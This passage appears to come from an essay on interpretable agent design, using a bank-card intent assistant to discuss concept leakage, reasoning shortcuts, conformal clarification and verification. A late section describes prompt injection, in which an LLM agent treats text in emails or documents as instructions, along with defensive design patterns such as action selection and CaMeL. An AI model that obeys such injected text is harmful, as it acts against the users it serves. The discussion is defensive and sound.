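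Leakage gets worse when the list lacks a concept that the task needs. In another test, the answer was yes if at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. Knowing only those two signs allows at most 75% accuracy, because the answer is certain when they agree and a guess when they differ. (The paper gives the limit as about 83%, which looks like a mistake.) Jointly trained models got over 90%, because their values for the two concepts also carried information about the third number. Adding a spare, unnamed concept for the missing information didn't stop this, and in a separate test neither did forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated.

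In the bank's case, the recogniser might label both "My card is lost" and the same report in a regional dialect as "card is lost", but with a probability of 0.97 for the first and 0.71 for the second (invented figures). If the bank trained a fraud model on those probabilities, the model could treat speakers of the dialect differently, and the log would contain only a correct label and a probability for each message.

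### Concepts that already contain the answer

Sequential training also fails if the answer influences how developers mark the concepts. Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) built a concept bottleneck for text in *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*. They asked ChatGPT to list features of each class of text, such as positive and negative film reviews. A sentence encoder then scored how well each feature matched each review. A language model learned to reproduce those scores, and a simple linear layer learned to choose the class from them.

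This version classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 94.2% for a black box. Sun and colleagues then corrected the scores before training by setting a feature's score to zero for any review outside the class for which ChatGPT had listed that feature. Accuracy on the film reviews rose to 94.7%. On a much larger set of business reviews, it rose from 93.6% to 98.1%, level with the black box.

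Sun and colleagues describe this as fixing scores that didn't match human reasoning, and it probably does fix some. But suppose a reviewer loves a film and complains about its slow start. If "slow pacing" is on the list of negative concepts, its score becomes zero, even though the review contains that complaint. The language model therefore learns a concept closer to "slow pacing in a review whose author disliked the film". This makes the high accuracy weak evidence that the concepts, as a reader would understand them, are enough for the task. A bank would make the same mistake if it labelled its training messages by what its clerks eventually did.

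### Routes around the label

A readable label explains an answer only if the answer has to depend on it. Hudeček and Dušek (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Latent Dialogue Actions With Less Supervision*, built a dialogue system that chooses values for a set of variables before each reply. Each has 20 possible values, and together they were meant to show the kind of reply to come, such as an offer of a restaurant or a phone number. The variables feed a network that writes the reply. In a second version, this network also had an attention mechanism, which let it look back at the user's words.

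Attention made the variables much less informative. In versions without access to a database, a measure of how much information the variables shared with the replies fell from 0.53 to 0.04 in conversations with an in-car assistant, and from 0.42 to 0.06 in conversations about tourist information. On restaurant bookings, a decision tree given only the variables could identify the type of reply 75.3% of the time without attention and 61.6% with it. Hudeček and Dušek's explanation is that the network no longer needed the variables, because it could get the same information from the user's message.

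However, attention also made the system much more useful. On restaurant bookings with a database, among replies that named a restaurant, the share that named the correct one rose from 24% to 81%. The variables could not hold details such as names and phone numbers, so the system had to pass these on another way. In the pipeline, a slot carries these details in a form people can read.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes one remedy for leakage, a "side channel" that Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022. It lets the model predict the answer from both the image and the concepts, so the concepts no longer need to encode information missing from the concept list. This may reduce leakage, but the answer then depends partly on information that nobody can read. Koh and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that a person who corrects one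 concept can't be sure of the effect, because the side channel may still contain the uncorrected version.

### Probabilities, single labels and free text

A recogniser can pass its result to the core in several forms, which differ in how much else they let through.

| Form | Example | What else can pass | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Not arrived 0.28, lost 0.70, close 0.02 | Anything about the message that shifts the numbers, such as dialect or spelling | The numbers, but not what they reflect |
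| One label | Lost | Only what the choice between the labels reveals | Whether the label fits the message |
| Free text | "Says her card is lost but sounds unsure." | Anything the recogniser can put into words | The ordinary meaning of the words, but not how another model will use them |

Probabilities are fairly safe if a hand-written core uses them for one fixed purpose, such as asking the customer to confirm when the highest is below 0.8. The core then distinguishes only between high and low probabilities. Probabilities are riskier when the core is a learned model, like the network that told odd digits from even ones, because it can use differences in them that no person would notice.

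A rule can't act on arbitrary free text, so the core would need another black box to interpret it, even though free text looks the most transparent of the three because anyone can read it. That second model might respond to a word like "unsure" in ways the bank never intended. The summary could also mention the customer's tone or apparent age, which are irrelevant to whether she lost her card. A single label omits useful detail, but the bank can recover most of what it needs by adding slots with fixed values.

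### Reasoning shortcuts

Leakage adds something to a label's meaning, but a model can also give a label an entirely wrong meaning and still produce the right answers. Suppose the developers of a self-driving car write a rule that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. They want a neural network to detect both, but their training data records only whether a human driver stopped for each image. The network might learn to report pedestrians as red lights and vice versa, and the car would still stop in all the right places.

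Marconato and colleagues used this driving case in a 2023 paper, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, to illustrate what they call reasoning shortcuts. A reasoning shortcut occurs when a learned component assigns wrong meanings to symbols and the final answers still come out right in training. If *c* is what is really in the image and *α*(*c*) is what the network reports, then training on answers alone can't rule out any *α* for which

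*f*(*α*(*c*)) = *f*(*c*) for every *c* in the training data.

An image can contain neither a pedestrian nor a red light, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. The rule gives "go" in the first case and "stop" in the other three. The network therefore has to label an empty road correctly, but it can label each of the other three situations as any of the three without changing the answer. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to satisfy the training data, and only one of them is right. The count doesn't measure how likely a shortcut is, since some of these labelings are easier for a real network to learn than others.

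The error becomes visible when the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues imagine using the same network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, so its rule is to stop only for pedestrians. Because the network swaps the labels for pedestrians and red lights, the ambulance stops at red lights and fails to stop for pedestrians. Every step from label to action is readable and correct, and years of faultless driving under the old rule would not have revealed the swap.

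Someone who looked at a few images alongside the network's labels would have noticed the problem at once. Marking concepts in the training data helps for the same reason. If the developers mark the images that contain only a pedestrian and those that contain only a red light, only three of the 27 possibilities remain. Marking the images that contain both leaves just the correct one.

The bank could create a shortcut by adding "card is stolen" to its list, with the same rule as "card is lost", and then training its recogniser only on whether the assistant took the right action. The assistant blocks the card under either label, so the recogniser could swap them without penalty. If it did, and the bank later added a rule that reports stolen cards to the police, customers who had only lost a card would be named in crime reports. Any estimate of expected loss becomes out of date when the rules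 change, and the bank's earlier estimate would have missed this risk because it counted confusion between "lost" and "stolen" as harmless.

### What connects a label to the world

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a more general argument in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He considers a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics behind the diagram doesn't use these words, even though they make it seem clear. Someone could replace "season" and "sprinkler" with random strings, or with terms about sleep and exercise, and every calculation would come out the same.

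Wentworth concludes that such a model seems clear mostly because of its labels. He thinks interpreting a model means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world, so a node called "tree" needs the same investigation as an unnamed neuron that seems to respond to trees. He even sees an advantage in neural networks, because nobody looks at an unlabelled neuron and assumes they know what it means.

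Several people in the discussion thought he had compared the wrong things. One pointed out that people call logical models interpretable because a person usually chose what each part means before building the model. A neural network would be interpretable too if its designer had set every weight by hand to match a chosen meaning. On this view, the obscurity comes from learning, so a logical model learned from data would be obscure too.

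Another objection was that a model's size affects how easy it is to understand, however its parameters are labelled. A model that needs five unlabelled parameters for a task is plainly easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is easy to understand. A defender of symbolic models replied that some very large ones remain understandable, such as GLEAMviz, a simulator of how epidemics spread. But people designed that simulator piece by piece, so it supports the point about learning as much as the point about size.

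A third group argued that a model's structure helps readers understand it even when its labels don't. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached, a reader at least knows what kind of calculation turns the inputs into the output. Discovering that much about a neural network would be a major achievement. One respondent partly agreed, but noted that without the procedure used to draw conclusions from it, a Bayesian network is a circuit much like a neural network.

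Wentworth's argument applies to the names of the bank-card assistant's intents. If the bank renamed them X1, X2 and X3, the core would run as before, but nobody reading "if X2, block the card" could tell whether the rule was sensible. The name "card is lost" makes the rule look sensible, but the name is accurate only if the recogniser picks that intent when customers say their card is lost. The argument doesn't apply to the action, because when the core blocks a card, the card stops working whatever the action is called.

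The objection about size matters here because the bank has only three labels, so it can compare each one with thousands of messages to find out what it means in practice. Nobody could do this for a model with a million learned nodes. The argument is therefore a good reason for the bank to check its labels against messages, but no reason to give up readable rules.

Names do affect behaviour when the recogniser is an LLM that chooses from a list in its prompt. It infers what "card is lost" covers from the words themselves, so it would do badly if the label were X2. But the meanings it infers are based on its training text and may not match the bank's. For example, the bank might count a card that has fallen behind a sofa as lost, while the LLM might not.

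### Translating language into logic

The bank's three intents can't express a request like "Block my card unless it turns up by Friday." Some designers therefore have an LLM translate the user's words into a formal language and pass the result to a solver, a program that draws conclusions by fixed logical rules. A correct translation of this request would be

not arrived by Friday → block the card.

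Suppose the LLM leaves out the "not", and the card arrives on Thursday. The solver will conclude that the bank should block the card, and its proof will be valid. Logicians call a solver sound if its conclusions always follow from its premises, but a sound solver can still start from premises that don't match what the customer wrote.

*A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) states the same condition for a system that answers general-knowledge questions: the output is certain to be true as long as the premises and the code are accurate. In this system, one small LLM writes down relevant facts, another translates them into code, and a solver called Clingo derives a yes or no answer. Restricting the translator to symbols that the code's grammar allows at each point reduced the share of unanswered questions from 17.8% to 1.5% and raised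 accuracy from 48.5% to 54.5%. An LLM that reasoned only in ordinary language reached 60.6%.

Chen attributes the remaining gap mostly to translations that were valid code but had the wrong meaning. For example, one premise might use "1519" and another "16th century", which the solver cannot compare. But Chen reached this conclusion by elimination and did not count the errors. The argument assumes that both systems start from equally good facts and that ordinary reasoning gains nothing from lucky answers or unwritten knowledge, both of which are doubtful. The models were also small and old, and 54.5% is barely better than guessing on yes-or-no questions.

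Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, separate the two kinds of error more carefully. They had seven LLMs translate logic puzzles into four formal notations, and used the identity

overall accuracy = (share of translations that the solver can read) × (share of those that give the right answer).

As a hypothetical example, suppose the solver could parse 90% of translations and 80% of those gave the right answer, for an overall accuracy of 72%. The 10% it couldn't parse would do little harm, because the solver would report an error and the agent could ask again. The remaining 18% would be dangerous, because the solver would accept them and return wrong answers.

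The averages over all the LLMs and prompts, on two sets of puzzles, were well short of reliable:

| Notation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pyke, a language of if-then rules | 45.8% |
| Answer set programming, the type of language that Clingo uses | 53.9% |
| First-order logic as written for NLTK, a programming library | 60.4% |
| First-order logic in its usual notation | 65.3% |

The last two rows use the same logic in different notations, and the same program solved both. The difference between their averages could be chance, but the choice of notation can evidently affect an LLM's accuracy. With the usual notation, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek rose from 15.8% to 33.2%.

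Better models and prompts helped a lot. GPT-4o-mini averaged 72.9% with the usual notation, and it and two other models reached 100% in their best runs. LLMs released since 2025 probably do better on average. However, these puzzles consist of statements like "Each cat is a carnivore", which are already close to logic, and bank customers rarely write that way.

Accuracy also overstates how many translations are correct. On one of the two sets, every puzzle has only two possible answers, so a bad translation will often give the right one by luck. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, because the answers can be right even when the symbols don't mean what they should. A fair test would have people compare the formal statements with the original sentences.

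*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a solver to work through statements already in logical form and query the LLM about the simplest ones. For each of these, the LLM answers separately whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. A yes to both means its knowledge is contradictory, and a no to both means its knowledge is incomplete. For example, the LLM could neither verify nor refute that the discovery of America took place in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it.

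In most logics, a single contradiction makes everything provable. Allen and colleagues used a logic that keeps contradictions local, and they proved that its guarantees still hold when an LLM supplies the truth values. They tested it on a knowledge base about medicine safety, with 228 stated facts and 712 inferences. The system found 92 contradictions that corresponded to medically significant errors, such as the inference that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma.

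That check is valuable, but it guarantees only that the conclusions follow from the LLM's answers, which can be false. The method exposes a mistake only when the two sources disagree. If the LLM had also said that beta-blockers were safe in asthma, the method would have found no contradiction and treated the false conclusion as sound.

### Recognisers trained separately from the core

The bank could avoid most of these problems by training its recogniser on messages that people have labelled by intent, freezing it, writing the rules by hand and passing on only the most likely label. The recogniser and the core never train together, so training can't push the recogniser to encode extra information in its labels. The core receives neither the probabilities nor the message, so its rules can use only the label. The recogniser learns from intents, so training on final answers can't create a reasoning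 shortcut.

Each of these protections depends on a detail that a later improvement could easily undo. If a developer replaces the hand-written rules with a model that learns from the recogniser's scores, even a frozen recogniser can leak information, as the experiment with the missing fours and fives showed. A developer might also replace the rules with an LLM and give it the customer's message as well as the label, for context. The label would still appear in the log, but the action might no longer depend on it. Retraining the recogniser on whether customers complained would bring back the conditions for a shortcut, because a customer won't complain that the bank filed her report under "stolen" instead of "lost" if it rightly blocked her card.

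Freezing the recogniser doesn't prevent ordinary misrecognition, and it doesn't keep the labels matched to the world. The training examples fixed what "card is lost" means, but circumstances can change. If the bank starts to offer cards that exist only on a phone, customers will write that they have lost a card when they have deleted an app, and the recogniser will apply a meaning that nobody chose for this case. A translator from language to logic has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it can produce a new formula for every message and the bank can't check them all in advance.

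If a bank rents an LLM as its recogniser and the provider updates the model, the meaning of "card is lost" can change overnight, even though the list of intents, the rules and the log format stay the same.

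## Methods for limiting the harm a black-box component can cause

The bank can limit the damage its recogniser causes in several ways, even though it can't prevent every wrong label and may not notice when a label's meaning shifts. Each method's guarantee rests on an assumption that may not hold in practice.

### What a closed list of actions guarantees

The simplest protection is a closed list of actions, and the bank-card assistant already has one, with three actions. An error in the recogniser can only make the assistant choose the wrong action from that list. The largest loss in the bank's table is 300, for treating a lost card as a late one, so 300 is the most the bank can lose from one misread message. The bank can know this without testing the recogniser, because the limit would hold even if the recogniser were always wrong.

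The limit covers only the situations in the table. If a customer writes that a stranger is emptying her account, none of the three actions helps her, and the loss could be far more than 300.

The limit applies to each message separately, so if an update made the recogniser label every message "close my account", the assistant could close thousands of accounts in a morning without breaking it. An hourly cap on closures, which only a member of staff can lift, would limit the total as well.

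A closed list also limits how much hidden information a label can carry. A label from a list of *K* conveys at most log₂ *K* bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. A list of three labels allows about 1.6 bits, and a list of 77 allows about 6.3.

Geoffrey Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) gives such limits a practical meaning by measuring how much an output improves someone's chance of guessing a secret on the first try. An observer who sees one of *K* possible labels has at most one guess per label, so the chance of success grows at most *K*-fold. Suppose the recogniser had learned a customer's four-digit PIN. A blind guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and a guess based on one of the bank's three labels has at most a 3 in 10,000 chance.

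These small amounts of information add up over a conversation. Nine labels in a row can form 3⁹ = 19,683 different sequences, more than enough to give every four-digit PIN its own sequence. The limit therefore offers much less protection if the core remembers earlier labels. A few bits can also be enough for a harmful decision, since a single bit passed to a fraud model could encode whether a customer belongs to a particular ethnic group.

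Each slot adds bits to the total. Choosing between a customer's two cards adds one bit, but a free-text slot of 20 letters or spaces adds about 95, enough for the PIN and a remark about the customer. Open slots also weaken the limit on harm. If the assistant could transfer any amount of money, its worst action would be to empty the account. The core should therefore check each slot against a fixed range or the customer's own records.

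### When the output isn't on the list

An LLM recogniser can write something that isn't on the list, as Claude did when it combined flight labels on ATIS, so the core needs a rule for this case. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) gives a strict one. In its design, ordinary code calculates how probable each possible situation is, and an LLM then picks an action from a menu, a role that Wahde and Virgolin would forbid a black box to have. The LLM must answer with a single line in a fixed format, and the system accepts only an exact match. If the match fails, the system asks once more with the LLM's randomness set to zero. If that fails too, it takes a default action that the designers chose in advance.

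This guarantees that the agent never takes an action outside the menu, but it protects the user only if the default is harmless. In one test problem, the agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger, and the default is to listen again before opening either. None of the bank's three actions is as safe, because even giving a delivery status can cost 300 if the card is lost. The bank's default should be to pass the message to a clerk.

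Chattopadhayay and Halder also record how often the system uses the default. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system of several LLM agents for medical diagnosis, shows why this record is useful. The LLMs often wrapped their answers in formatting marks even when the prompt told them not to. The software couldn't read the wrapped answers, so it silently used a fixed fallback to choose the next step, even though the LLM's choice may have been good.

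In the project's worst run, Gemini also returned blank output about 3.8% of the time. The developers made the software remove the formatting marks, retry after a blank and tell the user if every retry failed. If the bank's assistant silently used a default for 3.8% of messages, the defaults would affect more customers than its recogniser's errors, which occur in 3.3% of messages.

### When to ask instead of acting

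When a label is on the list but doubtful, the assistant can abstain by asking the customer or passing the case to a person. The classic rule for when to abstain comes from C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) and follows from the loss table in a few steps.

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability, given the message, that the customer's true intent is *i*. If the assistant acts on label *j*, its expected loss is

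*R*(*j*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ × *L*(*i*, *j*).

Suppose a question costs *c* and always reveals the true intent. The assistant deals with each message separately, so it keeps the total loss lowest by choosing the cheapest option each time. Without asking, the best it can do is the smallest *R*(*j*). It should therefore ask whenever

minⱼ *R*(*j*) > *c*.

If every error causes the same loss *L*, this rule simplifies to asking a question when the highest probability is below 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the loss from asking. If *c* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.95 when *L* is 10 and 0.9975 when *L* is 200.

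The bank's errors have very different costs, so it needs the full rule. Take a message to which the recogniser gives probabilities of 0.28 for "not arrived", 0.70 for "lost" and 0.02 for "close":

| Action | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Send the delivery status | 0.70 × 300 + 0.02 × 5 | 210.1 |
| Block the card | 0.28 × 10 + 0.02 × 10 | 3.0 |
| Close the account | 0.28 × 200 + 0.70 × 200 | 196.0 |

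Blocking the card is the best of the three, but it still costs more than a question, so the assistant should ask.

Under the rule, the assistant should also ask a question in some cases that look settled. Suppose a card is either lost, with probability *p*, or merely late. Sending the status has an expected loss of 300*p*, and blocking the card has an expected loss of 10(1 − *p*). Blocking is better than sending the status when *p* is above about 3.2%, but asking is better than either when *p* is between about 0.17% and 95%. An assistant that is 99% sure the card is late should therefore still ask.

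This requires very accurate probabilities. If the recogniser reports a 0.1% chance that a card is lost when the real frequency is 1%, the assistant won't ask, and it will lose an average of 3 per message instead of the predicted 0.3. The bank can compare the reported probabilities with how often the labels turn out to be right, but checking such small probabilities would take many thousands of labelled messages. The rule fails for out-of-scope requests, because the three probabilities add up to 1 even when none of the intents is correct.

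Wahde and Virgolin suggest that DAISY ask for confirmation when its similarity score is too low, which is a simpler version of Chow's rule. This version uses one threshold for every request, although the bank needs a much stricter one for closing an account than for blocking a card, given its losses from a mistake in each case. The harm done by stopping to ask can also vary. A thief may be using a lost card while the customer decides how to reply, so the assistant should block the card temporarily and ask afterwards.

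### What confirmation saves the bank

The bank can avoid relying on the probability for each message by deciding, for each label, whether to ask before acting. The loss table shows how risky each label is on average:

| Recogniser's label | Share of messages | Expected loss of acting without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrived | 68.75% | 3.28 |
| Lost | 25.85% | 0.72 |
| Close | 5.40% | 22.22 |

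Suppose asking a question adds a loss of 0.5, mostly for the customer's time, and catches 95% of errors, after which the assistant does the right thing. (These figures are invented, like those in the loss table.) Asking before closing an account affects 5.4% of messages, so it adds 0.027 to the average loss. Wrong closures made up 1.20 of the original loss of 3.64, and asking removes 1.14 of that, so the expected loss falls to about 2.53.

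Most of the remaining loss from errors comes from lost cards that the recogniser misclassifies as late. Before sending a delivery status, the assistant could ask whether the card might be lost. It would ask more than two thirds of customers, which would add 0.34 to the average cost but remove about 2.14 of the loss from errors.

| When the assistant asks | Cost of questions | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
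|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Before closing an account | 0.03 | 2.50 | 2.53 |
| Also before sending a delivery status | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Before every action | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

Also asking before blocking a card saves only another 0.05 in this calculation, which leaves out the risk of delay when the card is lost. The bank would therefore do better to block the card immediately and offer to reverse the block.

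The 95% figure assumes that customers read the question. If they often press "yes" without reading and the two questions catch only half of the errors, the total rises from 0.73 to about 2.28. The question about closing an account would still be worth asking if it caught one wrong closure in 40. The question about lost cards would have to catch about 15% of errors to be worth asking, because many more customers receive it.

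Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. They offer no measurements, but the bank's figures show how this could happen. Only about one in 90 questions about a late card would go to someone whose card was lost. A clerk who confirms hundreds of labels a day has far more opportunity to get into the habit of dismissing the question than a customer who contacts the bank once a year.

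It can help to word the confirmation question so that the customer has to choose, as in "Did the card never arrive, or did you have it and lose it?" Customers are more likely to say yes automatically to "Shall I go ahead?" The question should also state the consequence, for example that closing the account will stop all the customer's cards today. Buttons are safer than a free-text reply, which the recogniser could misread for the same reason as the original message.

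### Sets of intents with a guaranteed error rate

Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, and confirming by label treats a clear message in the same way as a vague one. Conformal prediction avoids both problems. It produces a set of intents that contains the true one with a probability the bank chooses, even if the recogniser's own probabilities are badly wrong. To miss the true intent no more than a share *α* of the time, the bank follows four steps:

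1. Collect *n* messages that the recogniser hasn't trained on, and have people mark the true intents.
2. Score each message as 1 minus the probability that the recogniser gave to its true intent. A high score means the recogniser was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and let *q* be the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
4. For a new message, keep every intent with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

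With 999 messages and *α* = 5%, *q* is the 950th score. If that score is 0.80, the set for a new message contains every intent with a probability of at least 0.20. For the message with probabilities of 0.28, 0.70 and 0.02, the set would contain "not arrived" and "lost", and the assistant could ask the customer which she meant.

If the new message comes from the same source as the other *n*, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the *n* + 1 positions when all the scores are sorted together. The score is therefore no higher than *q* with probability at least 1 − *α*, and when it is no higher than *q*, the set contains the true intent. A poor recogniser makes the sets larger and the questions longer, but the guarantee still holds.

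In a method that den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, the size of the set determines what the agent does. If the set has one intent, the agent acts on it. If it has a few, an LLM writes a clarification question that offers them. If it has too many, usually more than seven, the agent asks the customer to rephrase or passes the message to a person. Four of their tests show how much the results depend on the messages:

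| Messages | Chosen target | True intent in set | Sets with one intent | Average options per question | Too ambiguous to ask about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 99% | 99% | 98% | 2.5 | 0% |
| CLINC150, listed intents only | 99% | 99% | 97% | 2.7 | 0% |
| Banking77 | 97% | 98% | 73% | 2.8 | 4% |
| Dutch banking messages | 90% | 91% | 25% | 3.5 | 11% |

The method met its target every time. The last row is the most relevant to a bank because it comes from real industry data, and two of the four researchers work for the Dutch bank ING. Roughly two thirds of those customers would have received a clarification question, even though the target was only 90%. Many of the messages the method rejected could fit several intents based on their wording alone. Always offering the five most likely intents also reached 91%, but would have meant questioning every customer.

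The guarantee is an average over all messages. Sets that contain the true intent 95% of the time could do so for 99% of messages from four fifths of customers and only 79% from the rest. The guarantee also doesn't cover how often the agent is right when it acts without asking. In the Dutch test, where a quarter of the sets contained one intent, up to about 40% of those single intents could have been wrong without breaking the 90% target. The bank can get a stronger guarantee against a serious error by calculating *q* from lost-card messages alone. This controls how often the set omits "lost" when a card is lost.

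The proof also assumes that new messages resemble the old ones, so the guarantee can fail when the bank launches a new product or customers start writing differently. The guarantee can't cover out-of-scope requests, because no set of listed intents contains the true one. When den Hengst and colleagues treated rejected messages as out of scope, the F1 score on CLINC150 was 0.07. It rose to 0.91 after they tuned the settings on examples of out-of-scope requests, but those settings would have led to more and longer questions for ordinary customers.

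*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) instead uses the set to remove unlikely answers from a multiple-choice question, then gives the shorter list back to the LLM. The user doesn't have to answer a question, but if the set has left out the right answer, the LLM can no longer choose it from the list. When a mistake would be serious, it makes more sense to ask the customer, who knows what she meant.

### Keeping what the agent reads apart from what it does

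Many agents read emails, documents or web pages, and an LLM may treat a sentence in one of them as an instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an LLM has read text from an untrusted source, the agent's design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to build such agents.

The action-selector pattern is the strictest method. The LLM translates a request into one of a set of predefined actions and never sees the results of those actions, so text in a customer's records or in a document can't affect which action it chooses. The pattern is close to Wahde and Virgolin's pipeline, but its purpose is security rather than readability. In a version for a furniture shop, the agent uses cosine similarity to compare each message with a list of approved requests, as DAISY does.

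This pattern limits the agent to what its designers foresaw, so the shop's agent would refuse a reasonable request that resembled nothing on its list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider an assistant that finds and sorts files on a computer. With this pattern, most of the work goes into writing the predefined commands, and the assistant loses most of the LLM's ability to search by meaning. The actions on the list also have to be safe for any user to request. If the shop's agent can cancel orders, for example, it must check who the customer is so that one customer can't cancel another's order.

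A more flexible design has the LLM choose all its actions before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the LLM plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. Text in the calendar can't change these steps or add new ones.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends this idea. The LLM writes a complete program for the task, and ordinary software runs it. The program can call tools and use a second LLM, which has no access to tools, to process text. The program fixes in advance what the agent may do with each piece of text. Unlike a simple list of steps, it can include calculations and conditions.

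Planning ahead prevents the agent from changing its approach in response to what it finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers questions from a database. If the LLM never sees the results, it can't judge whether they answer the question or whether to try another query. Similarly, a bank customer's delivery record might show that the courier left her card with a neighbour, and a program written in advance may have no step for that.

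These designs fix the steps of the plan, but none of them checks whether the text passed through those steps is true. If the calendar gives the wrong time for a meeting, the assistant will email the wrong time to the boss. Similarly, if a bank used a second LLM to read a customer's new address from a scanned letter and the LLM misread the house number, the program would send her replacement card to the wrong address.

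Fixed formats can limit the damage from false values. In one of the patterns, a separate LLM reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it contains an invoice, so a misleading file can at worst be wrongly counted as an invoice. Like the closed list for requests, this restricts the LLM to a fixed set of answers. An address has too many possible values to list, so the bank would have to confirm it with the customer.

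### The probability that the whole system fails

A bank may also want to know how likely a customer is to come to harm over a whole conversation, not just from one message. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of calculation for an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. The black box is a neural network called TaxiNet, which estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A controller then uses a short list of rules that anyone can read to turn left, turn right or go straight on.

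To analyse the system, the team replaced the camera and network with a confusion matrix. They divided the aircraft's position into five zones and its heading into three, and counted TaxiNet's estimates on 11,108 images. For example, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified its heading correctly 67.5% of the time, as left 30.4% and as right 2.1%.

These probabilities go into a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. At every step, the model draws an estimate from the confusion matrix, applies the controller's rule and moves the aircraft. Software can then add up the probabilities of the paths that end in failure. The analysis covered two kinds of failure: moving more than 8 metres from the centre line, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway, and turning more than 35 degrees.

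The paper shows the results as graphs, but its printed model is simple enough to recalculate by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead has about a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves and a 1.7% chance of turning too far. Almost all of the 0.9% comes from one sequence of mistakes:

| True situation | Wrong move | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| On the centre line, pointing straight ahead | Turn right | 26.6% |
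| Right of centre, pointing right | Go straight on | 19.9% |
| Far right, pointing right | Go straight on | 17.2% |

Multiplying the three gives 0.91%. The network gets the position right only 62.4% of the time and the heading 70.0%, but the system seldom fails this quickly because a later estimate usually corrects an earlier mistake. The risk grows with each additional move.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects an image when activity inside the network matches a pattern linked to past errors. The system then takes another image, and it stops if the guard rejects ten in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. On those, accuracy rose only slightly, to 65.8% for position and 76% for heading, but that was enough to more than halve the chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves, to about 0.4%, and the chance of turning too far, to about 0.8%.

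These figures assume that the mistakes are independent. But if glare makes the network misread one image, it will probably misread the next one too, and if the guard rejects one image, it may reject all ten. The same problem would arise if the bank modelled a conversation. Suppose the recogniser mistakes 3% of messages about lost cards for messages about late ones, and 80% of the customers who receive the wrong reply write again. If the second message also has a 3% chance of error, about 0.7% of lost cards stay active. If customers repeat the phrasing that caused the error and the second message has a 50% chance of error, 1.8% do.

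The analysis also assumes that the test images represent what the aircraft will see. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet gets the heading right for 91.25% of images in a bright collection and 53.87% in a dark one, so a matrix that pools the two would not accurately describe either. Watson and colleagues build a separate matrix for each condition and calculate a limit on the risk that holds for any order of bright and dark stretches. A bank could do the same for typed and spoken messages, or for different accents, if it knew which conditions to include.

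Even a representative sample gives only estimates of the error rates. The aircraft team calculated margins of error for the failure probabilities, but the calculation was too slow to go beyond three moves. They also left out mistakes that never occurred in the data, after a check on one smaller case suggested that this made little difference. The network never read "far left" as "right" in 398 images, for example, but it could still make that mistake up to about 0.75% of the time. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises several earlier methods for lacking guarantees that hold for a limited sample, and proposes using conformal sets to provide them.

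Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, account for both the limited sample and the change of conditions. They give each error rate a range instead of a single value and calculate the highest probability of failure possible within those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate how likely it is that the true error rates there fall within the ranges. This gives a two-part guarantee, such as 90% confidence that the system is safe at least 99% of the time (invented figures). If the provider of the bank's recogniser updated its model, the bank could label a new sample of messages and recalculate the confidence. If the confidence dropped sharply, the old safety figure might no longer apply.

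## What the restriction costs and what other designs offer

A readable core can handle only the requests its designers foresaw. The bank-card assistant, for example, can't help a customer who wants a higher credit limit, so the bank has to pay a clerk to help her.

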